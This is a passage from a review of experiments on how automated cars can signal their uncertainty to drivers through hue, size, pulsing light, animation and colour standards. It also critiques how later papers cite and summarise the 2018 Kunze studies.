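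An experiment from the year before suggests that people can reason about a system's reliability when the task gives them the levels. In *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of Reliability Displays for Automated Lane Keeping*, Noah, Gable and colleagues (2017) had people match displays for a lane-keeping system to levels of reliability. According to Kunze and colleagues, people were about equally accurate with qualitative, quantitative and representational displays, and found it easier to match displays centred on the system than those centred on the human.

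That last result doesn't fit well with the switch to urgency. A human-centred display presumably shows what the driver has to do, which is closer to urgency, while a system-centred one shows how well the car is doing, which is closer to uncertainty. Noah's participants did better with the system-centred display. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because matching a picture to a given level of reliability is easier than producing an order from an abstract idea. But the 2017 result is a reason to repeat the sorting task with a plainer question, such as "in which picture is the car least sure of itself?", before concluding that people can't judge uncertainty.

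### From the monitor to the windscreen

The hue scale ran from blue through purple to red, so the study doesn't test the green-to-red scale that many designers prefer. Kunze and colleagues warn that a scale between red and green might give different results. Purple looks like a mixture of blue and red, so people can place it between them without knowing what the colours mean. Yellow doesn't look like a mixture of green and red, and people who place it in the middle are probably relying on traffic lights. The result does show that hue can convey an order to people who haven't learned the scale as a traffic rule, which the olive, green and purple symbols on maps failed to do. The researchers also note that colours have different meanings in other cultures, but they did not test for this.

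Participants also saw all three levels side by side. Kunze and colleagues list this among the study's limits and call for tests that show one level at a time. Those tests matter most for movement, since people had trouble with its speeds even when they saw them side by side.

A monitor can also show things that a head-up display can't. Most head-up displays add light to the driver's view, so they can make a patch of road brighter but not darker. In the study's order for lightness, darker was more urgent, which would be hard to reproduce on a sunny road. Kunze notes that changing daylight may also make transparency unusable, because drivers can't judge how solid an overlay is if glare washes it out. These problems affect hue less than lightness or transparency, though sunlight can wash out colours too. The graphics also have to stay aligned with the road as the car moves, which Kunze expects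 to be difficult.

No participant judged the barriers and the bars together, although the layout was designed to show both at once. If the barriers are purple and the bars are red, a driver has to combine two readings. Participants also never saw two variables change together, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding movement to a change of hue would make the level easier or harder to read.

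Kunze's thesis nevertheless sketches a combined design based on the results. The overlay changes from blue to red as uncertainty rises, and also changes in size to give people who can't rely on the colour a second cue. At the highest level it starts to pulse. Kunze chose size over transparency and lightness, which both had better sorting scores overall, because those two would make the hue harder to see. This reason for using size doesn't depend on it having a strong effect of its own.

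### Hue, size, movement and direction

Gerber and colleagues based their 2024 display, which placed animated bars beside a film, on four principles that they credit to the 2018 study. They state that Kunze and colleagues identified hue, size, movement and direction as having the strongest perceived impact on uncertainty. The 2018 results support this only for hue.

Hue ranked first in both sorting and preference. The next most preferred variables were transparency, frequency and saturation. In sorting, averaged over the two overlays, saturation, lightness and frequency followed hue, while size came seventh and movement eighth of the eleven. For steering, people liked transparency significantly more than either size or movement, and saturation significantly more than size.

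The eleven variables did not include direction of movement. Movement differed only in speed, and the study did not compare bars moving up with bars moving down. The closest variable was orientation, the angle of lines or bars in a still picture. The study recorded a "sorting direction", but this means which end of a scale people placed first.

The experiment also didn't measure how any of the variables affected perceived uncertainty. People sorted by urgency and then rated suitability, and neither task shows how much more uncertain a car seems when, for example, a bar turns red.

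The case for size is stronger than its overall rank suggests. Size scored 0.91 for the bars, slightly above frequency and transparency, and the bars are more similar than the barriers to the graphics that Gerber and colleagues used. Movement scored only 0.71 for the bars, so the case for it is weaker. Based on this experiment alone, a designer choosing variables for a set of bars would choose hue first and could justify size, but would have little reason to choose movement over pulsing.

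Elsewhere in the same paper, Gerber and colleagues describe the study more accurately. They write that its recommendation of hue and animation informed some of their design, and that the growing bars came from the earlier row of bars that showed the automation's ability. This is probably the better account of the display's origins. The choice of size, movement and direction therefore has less experimental support than the mistaken citation would lead a reader to assume, though that doesn't make the display a bad one.

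Other later descriptions vary in the same way. The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) presents Kunze's work as using signs that change in size and transparency, which leaves out hue, the variable that did best. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) correctly cites the 2018 study for its main result, that hue is particularly effective at conveying urgency. The evidence cited is still the original study of 46 people, which used blue, purple and red overlays.

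## Experiments that vary the size and movement of lights and symbols

A driver watching a film would see one level at a time at the edge of view, which the sorting experiment didn't test. Kunze, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays*, came closer to those conditions with a strip of coloured lights. Later studies animated the lighting in a simulated car, the graphics of a takeover request, and the front of a car as pedestrians see it. Animation usually annoyed people, took more effort or made them look for longer, and it didn't speed up takeovers in the one study that measured them.

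### A strip of light at the edge of view

The 25 participants sat in a driving simulator running in automated mode. A 50-centimetre strip of 77 small lamps lay along the top of the centre console, which also held a tablet. Participants kept their eyes on a sticker in the middle of the tablet and answered questions on its touchscreen. An experimenter checked that they didn't look at the strip.

Kunze and colleagues varied six properties of a light strip, each at four levels. Hue ranged from blue to red, and the strip was red when they varied the other properties. Brightness ranged from dim to full. Size was how much of the strip was lit, and position was where along the strip the light appeared. For pulse, the strip flashed 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 or 3 times a second. The researchers went no higher because faster flashing can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. For movement, light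 travelled from the centre of the strip to both ends at four speeds.

Participants saw the four levels of a variable in the intended order, and then one at a time in random order. They scored each of these single lights from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each of the four levels, rather than picking one level. If the strip was pulsing at the second rate, someone who was fairly sure of this but couldn't quite rule out the third rate might give the four levels 1, 8, 5 and 0. Someone with no idea might give all four a 5.

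The researchers averaged these scores over the group. A level counted as correctly identified if its average was the highest of the four. The margin over the next highest average, which would be 3 in the example, shows how clearly people told the level apart from the others. At the end, participants rated two statements about each variable from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that it logically communicated how capable the system was of driving safely. According to Kunze's thesis, the other was that the light was annoying, though the 2018 paper reports this rating as interruption.

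| Variable | Levels identified | Smallest margin | Logic | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 4 of 4 | 0.60 | 5.32 | 2.24 |
| Pulse | 4 of 4 | 0.60 | 5.24 | 4.60 |
| Size | 4 of 4 | 0.32 | 5.04 | 3.00 |
| Movement | 2 of 4 | Below zero | 5.04 | 3.52 |
| Brightness | 4 of 4 | 0.04 | 4.32 | 2.92 |
| Position | 4 of 4 | 3.15 | 3.52 | 2.84 |

The paper gives movement a score of 50% because participants' answers were correct on average for two of the four speeds, the slowest and the fastest. The score does not directly measure how many participants were right. For each of the two middle speeds, a wrong level led by about one point.

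A variable can also have a perfect score and still confuse many people. Brightness scored correctly on all four levels, but on one of them by only 0.04 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that another 25 people could easily reverse. Kunze therefore advises against using either brightness or movement to show several levels.

People had already confused speeds of movement in the augmented reality study, where they could look straight at the graphics. Speed was therefore hard to read in two experiments with different graphics, though the same team ran both. Pulse did better than movement here, even though the researchers spaced the two in the same way. Kunze suggests that movement is the more complex signal. That seems plausible, since a pulse changes the whole strip at once, while a viewer has to follow a running light along it to judge the speed.

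The spacing of the flash rates may have made the upper levels harder to identify than necessary. Each step added 0.75 flashes a second, so the rate doubled between the first and second levels but rose by only a third between the third and fourth. Cybulski and Krassanakis later found that people did best with speeds on an exponential scale. Over the same range, each rate would be about 1.6 times the one before, giving roughly 0.75, 1.2, 1.9 and 3 flashes a second. Nobody seems to have rerun the light-strip test with such a scale. Using two or three levels would also help, because middle levels were harder to identify than extreme ones for most variables.

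Kunze and colleagues point out that their comparison between variables is limited because a shift in position can't be equated with a change in hue. A longer strip would have made position and size even easier to read, and a higher limit on flashing would have improved the results for pulse. The results apply only to a strip of this length in this location.

### Why the clearest variable made the least sense

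Position was by far the easiest variable to tell apart, with a smallest margin five times that of hue or pulse. It was also the only variable rated below 4, the middle of the scale, for logic. Participants rated it significantly less logical than hue, pulse, size and movement, which didn't differ significantly from one another.

People could tell the positions apart because a driver can compare a light at one end of the strip with the end itself and with the dashboard around it. Pulse speed has no such reference, so the driver has to remember how fast the other pulses were.

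Kunze gives two reasons for position's low logic rating. Uncertainty has no left or right, so a light further along the strip doesn't suggest more uncertainty. Position was also the only variable that didn't become more conspicuous at higher levels, whereas a longer, brighter, redder or faster light stands out more.

The low rating may have more to do with the strip's lack of markings than with the use of position. A fuel gauge also shows its level by the position of a needle, and drivers read it easily because the ends of the scale are marked. Marking one end of the strip "car unsure" might make it seem much less strange while keeping it clear. Opinions also varied more about position than about any other variable (a standard deviation of 2.04 points), so some participants evidently found it reasonable as it was.

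The high logic ratings also warrant some caution, because participants had seen every variable in its intended order before they rated it. A driver new to the strip might not take a longer light to mean that the car is less capable.

### Pulsing only when it matters

Participants found pulsing significantly more annoying than every other variable except movement. This would be a drawback on most screens, but a display in an automated car sometimes needs to interrupt a driver who is watching a film, and its designers have to decide when it should.

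Kunze uses a set of notification levels that Matthews and colleagues proposed in 2004. At "change blind", the lowest level at which anything is displayed, the graphic may change but the user shouldn't notice. "Make aware" is for information that deserves a little attention while the user carries on with something else. "Interrupt" is for information that needs the user's full attention for a moment. "Demand action", the highest level, requires the user to do something before the signal will stop. Matthews and colleagues recommended slow fades for changes at the lower levels, and more and faster motion at the higher ones.

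A driver might be watching a film as the car approaches fog on a motorway. In the first haze, the light strip might change slightly without the driver noticing. As the haze thickens, the driver notices a larger patch of light but keeps watching the film. When the car starts to have trouble with the lane markings, the strip should make the driver look up. In Kunze's version, "demand action" still comes before any takeover request and means that the driver should look at the road.

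Pulsing is annoying for the same reason that it is hard to ignore, so it suits the upper two levels of uncertainty. A competent automated car will spend most of a journey at the lowest level, and if a slow pulse marked that level, the driver would put up with an irritating light for hours on clear roads. Reserving the pulse for higher levels also makes its start more informative. Earlier research found that people easily notice something starting to move at the edge of their view, and a steady light that begins to pulse is probably more noticeable than a slow pulse that speeds up.

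The experiment supports this only indirectly. Participants gave pulsing a single annoyance rating after seeing all four rates, so the fastest may have caused most of the irritation and the slowest may have been quite tolerable. They also weren't watching a film. The paper says they were engaged in a secondary task, but that task was to answer questions about the strip on a tablet. Their ratings are therefore guesses about how a pulse would feel to someone absorbed in something else, and the experiment didn't measure whether such a person would notice it.

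Kunze based the first design for a full display on these results. Hue and size changed together from level to level. Pulsing started only at "interrupt", and its two rates came from the extremes of the tested range, which people had identified most reliably. Five usability experts then reviewed the design. In four comments, they called the "change blind" level unnecessary because the information is always somewhat relevant, and one suggestion was to leave the light off when uncertainty was very low. The experts also objected that a full strip of red appeared as early as "make aware", which left little room to signal anything worse. Kunze revised the display and later tested it in a simulator against one in the instrument cluster.

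### Steady, flashing and breathing light in a simulator

*Designing Transparency for Automated Driving* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2025), a study at Shenzhen University, tested whether the rhythm of a light changes what drivers do. The 54 participants, mostly students, rode in a simulated automated car with coloured ambient lighting. The light was green when the car's uncertainty was low, yellow when it was medium and red when it was high. Participants learned what the colours meant beforehand and worked on a number-search puzzle during the drive.

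One group saw a steady light. For another, the light flashed once every three seconds whatever its colour. For a third, it swelled and faded like breathing, with one cycle every five seconds in green, every three seconds in yellow and every second in red. Half the people in each group also saw a short text message when the light turned red, for example that the car was in dense fog with poor visibility.

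Each person went through eight events, including faded lane markings, roadworks, heavy rain and an unlit junction at night. Two ended in a takeover request. In one, a stopped vehicle appeared in dense fog 33 metres ahead, three seconds away, after the light had gone from green to yellow to red. Three seconds is far less than the ten that the UN regulation normally requires, so a driver who had prepared during the yellow and red phases should have had a large advantage.

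| Measure | Flashing or breathing, compared with steady light | Text, compared with no text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | No significant difference | Faster |
| Closest approach to a collision, in time | No significant difference | Safer margin |
| Steadiness in the lane | No significant difference | Less steady |
| Share of time looking at the road under red light | No significant difference | No significant difference |
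| Workload | Higher for both rhythms | No significant difference |
| Acceptance and perceived usefulness | No significant difference | Lower |

The rhythm of the light had no measurable effect on how people drove or where they looked, but it made the drive feel like more work. This fits the annoyance people reported with the pulsing strip in 2018.

The text helped people take over by explaining what was wrong, and some took over before the request came. No other addition in this experiment clearly improved takeovers. Participants with the text nevertheless judged the car less useful and less acceptable. Huang and colleagues suggest that they found the text redundant beside the light. It may also have reminded them that the car couldn't cope, in which case lower acceptance is not obviously a fault. The loss of steadiness is hard to interpret because drivers had to steer around a stopped vehicle,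 which itself changes their position in the lane.

Huang and colleagues recommend breathing light where safety matters most because, they say, it made people more aware of risk. Their evidence is that skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly, was higher with breathing light than with steady light. Flashing light didn't differ significantly from either. But the researchers didn't ask participants how risky the situation seemed. The arousal could equally have come from effort or irritation, and the same participants did report a higher workload. Breathing light also didn't make drivers look at the road or take over sooner, so it has not yet been shown to make anyone safer.

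Unlike the flashing light, the breathing light also sped up as uncertainty rose, so its speed and colour gave drivers the same information. The result for skin conductance could be due to the gentle swelling, the faster rate at red or the way speed and colour reinforced each other. Every group had coloured light, so the study can't show whether it was better than no light.

Huang and colleagues also seem to have counted repeated measurements of one person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look significant too often. With 54 people in six groups, a comparison between groups leaves at most 48 degrees of freedom for error, roughly the number of independent observations left once each group's average is known. They report 78 for the takeover measures and 95 or 96 for the questionnaires. The positive findings, including the advantage of the text, could therefore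 be a little less certain than they appear. Such an error wouldn't explain the lack of an effect of rhythm, but with about 18 people per rhythm, the study could have missed a modest one.

### Animated takeover graphics

In a car with a head-up display, animation could help the driver find the takeover request. In *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, Chen, Li and Chen (2026) tracked the eyes of 21 drivers aged 20 to 30 as they watched videos of automated drives on a monitor. Each video led to a takeover request for a broken-down vehicle or roadworks, seven seconds before a possible collision. The graphics showed the request, the reason for it and a recommended manoeuvre.

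In the static version, nothing changed once it had appeared. In the animated version, the warning icon grew to 120% of its size and shrank back twice a second, the text shifted from a neutral colour to a warning colour, and a line marking the recommended path flowed forwards. The researchers also varied whether everything appeared at once or in sequence, with the instruction first, the reason after 1.5 seconds and the manoeuvre after three.

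Drivers' eyes rested on the animated graphics for an average of 0.254 seconds at a time, compared with 0.219 seconds for the static ones. This could mean that the animation held their interest or was harder to take in. Animation had no significant overall effect on how soon drivers first looked at the graphics, or on how usable, acceptable or understandable they found them.

The overall result for the first look conceals a curious pattern.

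| Average time to first look | Everything at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.48 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| Animated | 0.93 seconds | 0.92 seconds |

When everything appeared at once, people looked at the animated version about half a second sooner, though Chen and colleagues don't report whether that difference is significant. When the graphics appeared in stages, people looked at the animated version more than half a second later, a significant difference. These opposite effects nearly cancel out in the average.

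Surprisingly, the pulsing icon delayed the first look. The colour change may be the reason, since the animated text started out neutral and may have been less noticeable at first than text that never changed. The flowing line also complicates the result, because the researchers left it out of the area in which they counted looks, so a driver who looked straight at it would have been recorded as not having looked yet.

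The study can't settle this because size, colour and flow always changed together. If the pulsing icon drew drivers' eyes to the display and the colour change discouraged them from looking, the combined result would not show either effect. An experimenter would need eight versions to separate the effects, one for each combination of the three changes being present or absent. Without that test, the result applies only to this set of animations and isn't evidence against a pulsing icon alone.

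These drivers also had no film to watch and were told to observe the road scene, so they were already looking at the right screen when the request appeared. A pulsing icon may matter more to a driver who is looking elsewhere. The graphics also announced a takeover that was already due, while an uncertainty display has to work in the minutes before. Longer looks at an animated graphic might be harmless during those minutes, or they might take drivers' eyes off the road on every foggy stretch.

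### Lights on the front of the car

Researchers have separated size, pattern and speed more carefully in lights for pedestrians. An automated car has no driver to nod or wave someone across the road, so designers have proposed signals on the outside. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, showed 40 students videos of an approaching car with a white light across its front. The light came in two sizes, one with twice the area of the other. It either blinked or swept from the middle to the edges, repeating every half second or every quarter of a second. Testing all eight combinations let the researchers examine each variable separately.

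Participants estimated the likelihood that the car had detected them at 73.44% on average with the larger light and 66.06% with the smaller one. The pattern and speed of the animation did not significantly affect this estimate. The effect of size was clear only when the car was five seconds away. At two and a half seconds, participants probably paid more attention to the car than to its lights.

The animation's speed did affect whether people expected the car to give way. They put the chance at 60% with the fast animation and 68% with the slow one. They also chose to wait more often in videos with the fast animation. When the car kept a constant speed, they waited in 353 of 640 trials with the fast animation and 248 of 640 with the slow one. When the car was braking, they waited in 93 and 44 trials respectively. The results consistently show less crossing with the faster animation, although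 the paper's abstract says there was more.

Participants explained that fast lights reminded them of ambulances, police cars, or drivers who flash their headlights to hurry someone along. This is the best evidence so far that an animation's speed can change a decision, at least when the two speeds compared are far apart. The effects were small, however. The fast blink also repeated four times a second, while Kunze and colleagues limited their strip to three to protect people with epilepsy, so a designer who followed that limit couldn't use the fast blink.

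Pedestrians and drivers may read the same light differently because they want to know different things. A pedestrian wants to know whether the car has seen them and will stop. A large, bright light seems to be directed at them, so it suggests that the car is aware of its surroundings and therefore more certain. In the augmented reality study by Kunze and colleagues, however, most drivers took a larger graphic as more urgent, which in an uncertainty display would mean a less certain car. The pedestrian results therefore do not support using size to show uncertainty inside a car, and they are another example of how the meaning of size depends on the setting.

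The results for speed apply more easily to drivers, since a fast light seems to mean "be careful" to both pedestrians and drivers. But a pedestrian can respond by standing still, while a driver has to stop what they are doing and work out what is wrong. The pedestrian is also looking straight at the car and can see whether it is braking, and braking mattered far more than any of the lights in these videos. A driver absorbed in a film has no comparable cue and may see the light only in their peripheral vision.

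People were more confident that a car with the larger light had detected them, but when the car kept a constant speed, they waited slightly more often (322 trials against 279). Evidently, people can believe that a car has detected them without believing that it will do what they want. Likewise, a driver could understand that a car has detected a hazard without concluding that the car can deal with it.

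### Which way the movement goes

None of these experiments compared different directions of movement as signs of uncertainty. The light on the 2018 strip always ran from the centre outwards, and only its speed changed. The augmented reality study and Gerber and colleagues' study of animated bars didn't isolate the effect of direction either.

The largest direct comparison of directions is an online experiment by Dey and colleagues, described by Xiao and colleagues, in which 400 people judged lights sweeping across the front of a vehicle. Inward sweeps, outward sweeps and sweeps that alternated between the two didn't differ significantly in how intuitive people found them. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a large difference. But the lights were meant to show people outside the car whether it would give way, and they only moved sideways, so the result is weak evidence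 about upward and downward movement.

Xiao and colleagues also mention an experiment by Song and colleagues in which arrows moving backwards made a vehicle seem safer when it braked, while arrows moving forwards had no such effect when it accelerated. Direction mattered there, but an arrow shows direction even when it is still. The arrows also matched the vehicle's physical motion, whereas uncertainty has no direction in space for a graphic to match.

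The closest anyone has come to comparing upward and downward movement as signs of uncertainty is a test of vibrations in the driver's seat. After the light-strip test, Kunze had the same 25 people feel vibrations that moved up or down the seat. They rated two statements from 1 to 7: that the pattern clearly meant the vehicle was struggling more than before, and that it clearly meant the vehicle was struggling less. Kunze chose "struggling" because people in pilot tests had again found "uncertainty" ambiguous. Kunze expected upward movement to suggest more trouble and downward movement to suggest less.

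| Direction of vibration | "Struggling more" | "Struggling less" |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 5.08 | 2.64 |
| Downward | 4.64 | 3.24 |

People took both upward and downward movement as a sign of growing trouble. Downward movement scored lower for "struggling less" than for "struggling more", so it didn't suggest relief. The gap between the two scores was wider for upward movement, which is a faint hint of the expected effect, but Kunze concluded that the results didn't confirm it. Even a vibration that gradually died away scored higher for "struggling more" (4.88) than for "struggling less" (3.04).

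This is probably because a vibrating seat feels like an alarm whatever pattern it follows. Moving light may have some of the same effect. If so, stripes that run down a bar to show that the car is recovering might still make the driver think something is wrong, and it would be safer to show recovery by stopping the movement.

Moving lights in a car can also suggest speed. In *ChaseLight*, Meschtscherjakov, Döttlinger and colleagues (2015) ran lights along the pillar beside the windscreen to help drivers keep to a set speed. In *Ambient light and its influence on driving experience*, Hooft van Huysduynen, Terken and colleagues moved a light along the same pillar at different speeds to investigate whether it could change how fast drivers felt they were going. Stripes flowing past a driver resemble the view from a moving car, so people might think of speed before uncertainty.

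There seems to be no proper test of direction, though one would be simple to run. Two groups would see the same design of bar with stripes moving at the same speed, upwards for one group and downwards for the other. They would be given no explanation of the display and asked how unsure the car seemed. Half of each group would see a tall bar and half a short one, in case the bar's height changes how people read the stripes. Until such a test is run, designers have no evidence that drivers will get any information from direction alone, and would do better to use another variable to show the level of uncertainty.

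## Colour scales from green to red

Designers often make an uncertainty display green when the car can handle the situation, yellow when it begins to have difficulty and red when the driver may soon have to take over, as Gerber and colleagues did with their animated bars. In the sorting experiment, hue scored above 0.95 for both overlays, but on a scale that ran from blue through purple to red. That result supports the claim that hue can show an order, but not the separate claims that red looks urgent or that green to red works better than other sets of hues. Only the last claim would justify choosing green, and it has the least evidence.

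### From traffic lights to warning lamps

Drivers already know red, yellow and green from the dashboard. Richardson, Revell and colleagues (2021), in *The iconography of vehicle automation*, trace the dashboard colours to the standardisation of traffic lights in the 1920s. For warning lamps, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1979) defined red as danger, yellow as caution and green as safe. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Symbols for controls, indicators and tell-tales* (ISO, 2021), defines the colours more specifically.

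| Colour | Meaning on a dashboard lamp |
|---|---|
| Red | Immediate or imminent danger to people, or very serious damage to equipment |
| Yellow or amber | Caution, a malfunction, operation outside normal limits, or a hazard in the longer term |
| Green | Safe, normal operation |

Blue is mainly for the main-beam headlamps. On heating controls, blue means cold and red means hot. The standard also allows one symbol to change colour as the condition changes, as a green-to-red uncertainty display does.

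ISO standards are voluntary, but UN rules for approving new cars make much of this colour code compulsory. UNECE's *Regulation No 121* (2016) fixes the colours of a long list of lamps, for example red for low oil pressure, yellow for low fuel and green for the direction indicators. Carmakers may choose the colour of anything outside the list, as long as they follow the ISO guidelines and don't mask a listed lamp. The regulation relaxes its colour requirements for warning lamps in a "common space", an area that shows different messages at different times.

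An uncertainty display isn't on the list, so the guidelines would presumably apply to it. Green, amber and red fit them easily, but a light strip running from blue through purple to red fits less well because ISO assigns no meaning to purple. The same colours might be acceptable on a shared screen if the approval authority treats it as a common space.

The regulation has changed since that text. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an amendment in force since September 2020 that lets seven functions change colour to show, for example, whether they are active or have failed. A further amendment, meant to adapt the regulation to automated vehicles, went to the UN's vehicle forum for its June 2026 meeting. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of this amendment mentions no change to the colour rules.

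Under a strict reading of the ISO meanings, an uncertainty display should rarely be red. If fog is making the lane markings harder for the car to detect, the car is outside its normal limits, but danger isn't imminent and the fog may clear, so amber fits. If the display turns red at this point, the designer also has no stronger colour left for the takeover request. Kunze's usability experts made much the same complaint about a light strip that went fully red too early. It would be more consistent to keep red for the last level before a request, or for the request itself.

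### What drivers may take green to mean

On most dashboards, green indicates the state of a device rather than conditions on the road. A green arrow shows that the indicator is flashing, and drivers don't take it to mean that it is safe to turn. In 2019 an expert from the carmakers' association OICA explained the colour code to UN regulators and described green as "function running", according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs.

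Green on an uncertainty display refers to the next stretch of road. One driver might take it to mean that the system is on, another that the car expects no trouble, and a third that it is safe to ignore the road.

In a Level 3 car, the third driver is nearly right, though the car's assessment of the fog may be wrong. A driver might also take "safe" to mean more than the designer intended, fall asleep, and be unable to respond to a takeover request.

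Some cars will offer Level 3 driving on motorways and Level 2 elsewhere, and ignoring the road is always dangerous at Level 2. If the same green bar appears in both modes, a driver who has learned on the motorway that green means "no need to look" may keep that habit in town.

Green may also already be used to show that the automation is on. Richardson and colleagues report that the icon for active automation was green, white or blue in different cars. MEDIATOR (2023), a European research project on how drivers and automated cars share control, recommends that all brands use the same colours for driving modes, so that a colour means the same thing in every car. If a car shows a green steering wheel icon while the automation is on, and a bar beside it that turns from green to yellow as fog gathers, the driver has to remember that the icon shows whether the automation is on and the bar shows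 how uncertain it is.

A designer can avoid most of this by using no hue for the lowest level. ISO allows white where none of the other meanings applies, and a small white light would show that the display is working without suggesting that all is well. Leaving the light off, as one of Kunze's experts suggested, would be even less irritating, but drivers couldn't tell whether the strip was off or broken.

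### Blue-to-red lines on the road

The largest recent experiments with colour to show uncertainty didn't use green either. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) drew lines on the road to show the predicted paths of an automated car and the vehicles around it. These predictions become less certain further ahead, so each line could show uncertainty along its length.

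In the first study, 280 people in the United States each watched a two-minute video of a simulated ride through a busy city. The predicted path was a single line, a double line marking the edges of the vehicle, or a cone. It was either white or coloured, with blue near the vehicle for high certainty and red at the far end for low certainty, and it was either solid or faded out with distance. Twelve groups each saw a different combination of these options, and a thirteenth saw no paths. The researchers explained the colours and the fading beforehand. Afterwards, participants rated their trust, how safe they felt, how much mental effort the ride took and how well they understood it.

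Colley and colleagues write in the body of their paper that no version was clearly best, but in the abstract they write that colour conveyed uncertainty best. The results don't support the claim in the abstract. Trust, perceived safety and mental load didn't differ significantly between the thirteen groups, and none of the reported tests showed an overall effect of colour. Colley and colleagues chose the coloured line for their next study because earlier work had used colour, including the sorting experiment by Kunze and colleagues. They dropped the fading because people understood the ride slightly less well with it.

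Colour was therefore chosen largely because of the 2018 result, and the 2023 paper does not independently confirm that result.

The best evidence in the first study that colour made a difference is that, when the lines didn't fade, people rated the situation as less demanding with coloured lines than with white ones. The p-value for this pattern was 0.043, meaning chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 4% of the time. The researchers ran dozens of tests, so a few results like this would turn up even if colour made no difference.

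The first study also could not show that people read uncertainty from colour, because nobody asked them how uncertain any prediction was. Every coloured line ran from blue to red whatever the traffic was doing, so someone who ignored the colours missed only the general point that the far end of a prediction is less reliable than the near end. Unlike a bar that changes as fog thickens, the colours gave the driver no new information about current conditions.

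In the second study, 238 other people in the United States watched nearly seven minutes of film from a real test car. Some saw the car's planned path, some saw the predicted paths of other vehicles, some saw both and some saw neither. Software had calculated these paths from the car's sensor data, predicting those of the other vehicles three seconds ahead. The lines showing the paths all ran from blue to red, so this study didn't test colour.

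| Measure | Showing the car's own planned path | Showing other vehicles' predicted paths |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | Higher: 3.71 against 3.41 | No significant effect |
| Perceived safety | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Mental load | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Rating of the car's steering (1 to 7) | No significant overall effect | Higher: 5.93 against 5.51 |
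| Rating of its braking and accelerating (1 to 7) | No significant effect | Higher: 5.67 against 5.24 |

The abstract again claims more than the analysis supports. It says that the paths of other vehicles made people feel safer, but only the car's own path had an effect on perceived safety that came close to significance.

The rise in trust is hard to interpret as a success. A researcher drove the test car to free its computers for recording, so participants who trusted the automation more were partly judging a human driver. One participant wrote that the colours on the planned path raised doubts about whether the car could manage the driving, which would be the right reaction if the car was having trouble.

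A more useful finding is that, in both studies, people who watched coloured predictions on the road reported no more mental effort than people who saw none. However, the participants were sitting at a computer with nothing else to do and had been asked to pay attention throughout the ride.

### Red and blue light at a takeover request

A 2023 driving-simulator experiment in Delft gives a better idea of what red adds. Forty-five drivers aged 18 to 28 played Angry Birds on a phone while the simulated car drove itself along a foggy motorway. The car signalled them to brake four times in half an hour. One group of 15 heard only a sound. The other two groups heard the same sound and saw light around the cabin and a screen showing a brake pedal and the word "Brake", all in red for one group and in blue for the other.

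Drivers found the red light far more urgent than the blue, with average ratings of 3.92 and 2.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. But when drivers rated the urgency of each takeover request straight after it, the red and blue groups didn't differ significantly. By then they had heard an alarm, read an instruction and seen the car in front braking hard, so the hue of the light probably added little to their sense of urgency.

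Takeover performance didn't differ significantly between red and blue either. Compared with drivers who heard only the sound, the red group reacted 0.42 seconds sooner on average and the blue group 0.15 seconds sooner. A car at 100 km/h travels 7.5 metres in the 0.27 seconds between the two colours. A real advantage of that size would matter, but an experiment with 15 people per group could easily miss it, so the result is better described as inconclusive than as proof that colour makes no difference.

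The share of successful takeovers is inconclusive because the car braked by itself whenever a collision was less than two seconds away. It did so in most of the takeovers, often without the drivers realising.

Each driver in Delft saw only one colour, which came on with the request and went off afterwards. The experiment compared two alarms, so it can't show whether drivers would notice a light changing colour in the minutes before an alarm. It supports the common belief that red feels urgent to drivers, but suggests that this feeling may not make them brake faster.

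### Drivers who confuse red with green

The human eye distinguishes colours with three kinds of light-sensitive cells called cones, which respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths. People tell red from green by the difference between the responses of the long- and medium-wavelength cones. In red-green colour vision deficiency, one of these two kinds is missing or responds too much like the other. If the fault is in the long-wavelength cones, the milder form is called protanomaly and the complete form protanopia. If it is in the medium-wavelength cones, they are called deuteranomaly and deuteranopia.

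Red-green colour vision deficiency is much more common in men because the genes for the two kinds of cone involved are on the X chromosome, and men have only one copy of it. Among people of northern European descent, the deficiency affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women. Rates are lower in many other populations.

These drivers manage at traffic lights partly because vertical signals have red at the top. A single lamp or strip that turns from green to red has no such cue, so someone who can't tell the colours apart may mistake the highest level for the lowest, which is the worst error an uncertainty display can cause.

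For this reason, Kunze and colleagues avoided traffic-light colours in their light-strip experiment and used a scale from blue to red, which people commonly associate with cold and hot. Their 25 participants had no diagnosed visual impairment, so the results don't show whether the change would help the people it was meant for.

A scale from blue through purple to red would probably only partly help drivers with red-green deficiency. Blue and red are much easier to tell apart than green and red, but purple looks like blue to many people with the deficiency, because the two colours differ mainly in how much red they contain. These drivers might therefore miss the first step of the scale. This is less serious than confusing its two ends, since blue and purple both stand for fairly low uncertainty. Drivers might also associate blue and red with cold and hot, and mistake a blue light on top of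 the centre console, close to where many cars have their heating controls, for part of the air conditioning.

### Why yellow is a poor middle colour

Differences in brightness could help drivers who confuse hues, because nearly all of them can still tell light from dark. But brightness has to rise or fall steadily along the scale, which it doesn't from pure green through yellow to red.

The brightness of a colour on a standard screen can be calculated as its relative luminance, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white:

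L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 1. Green has the largest weight because green light looks much brighter than the same amount of red or blue. The values must be linear, meaning proportional to the light the screen gives off. The colour codes from 0 to 255 that designers normally use aren't linear. A code of 128 is half the maximum but produces only about 22% of the light. Codes of 0 and 255 convert directly to 0 and 1, which makes the pure colours easy to work out.

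| Colour | R | G | B | Relative luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.715 |
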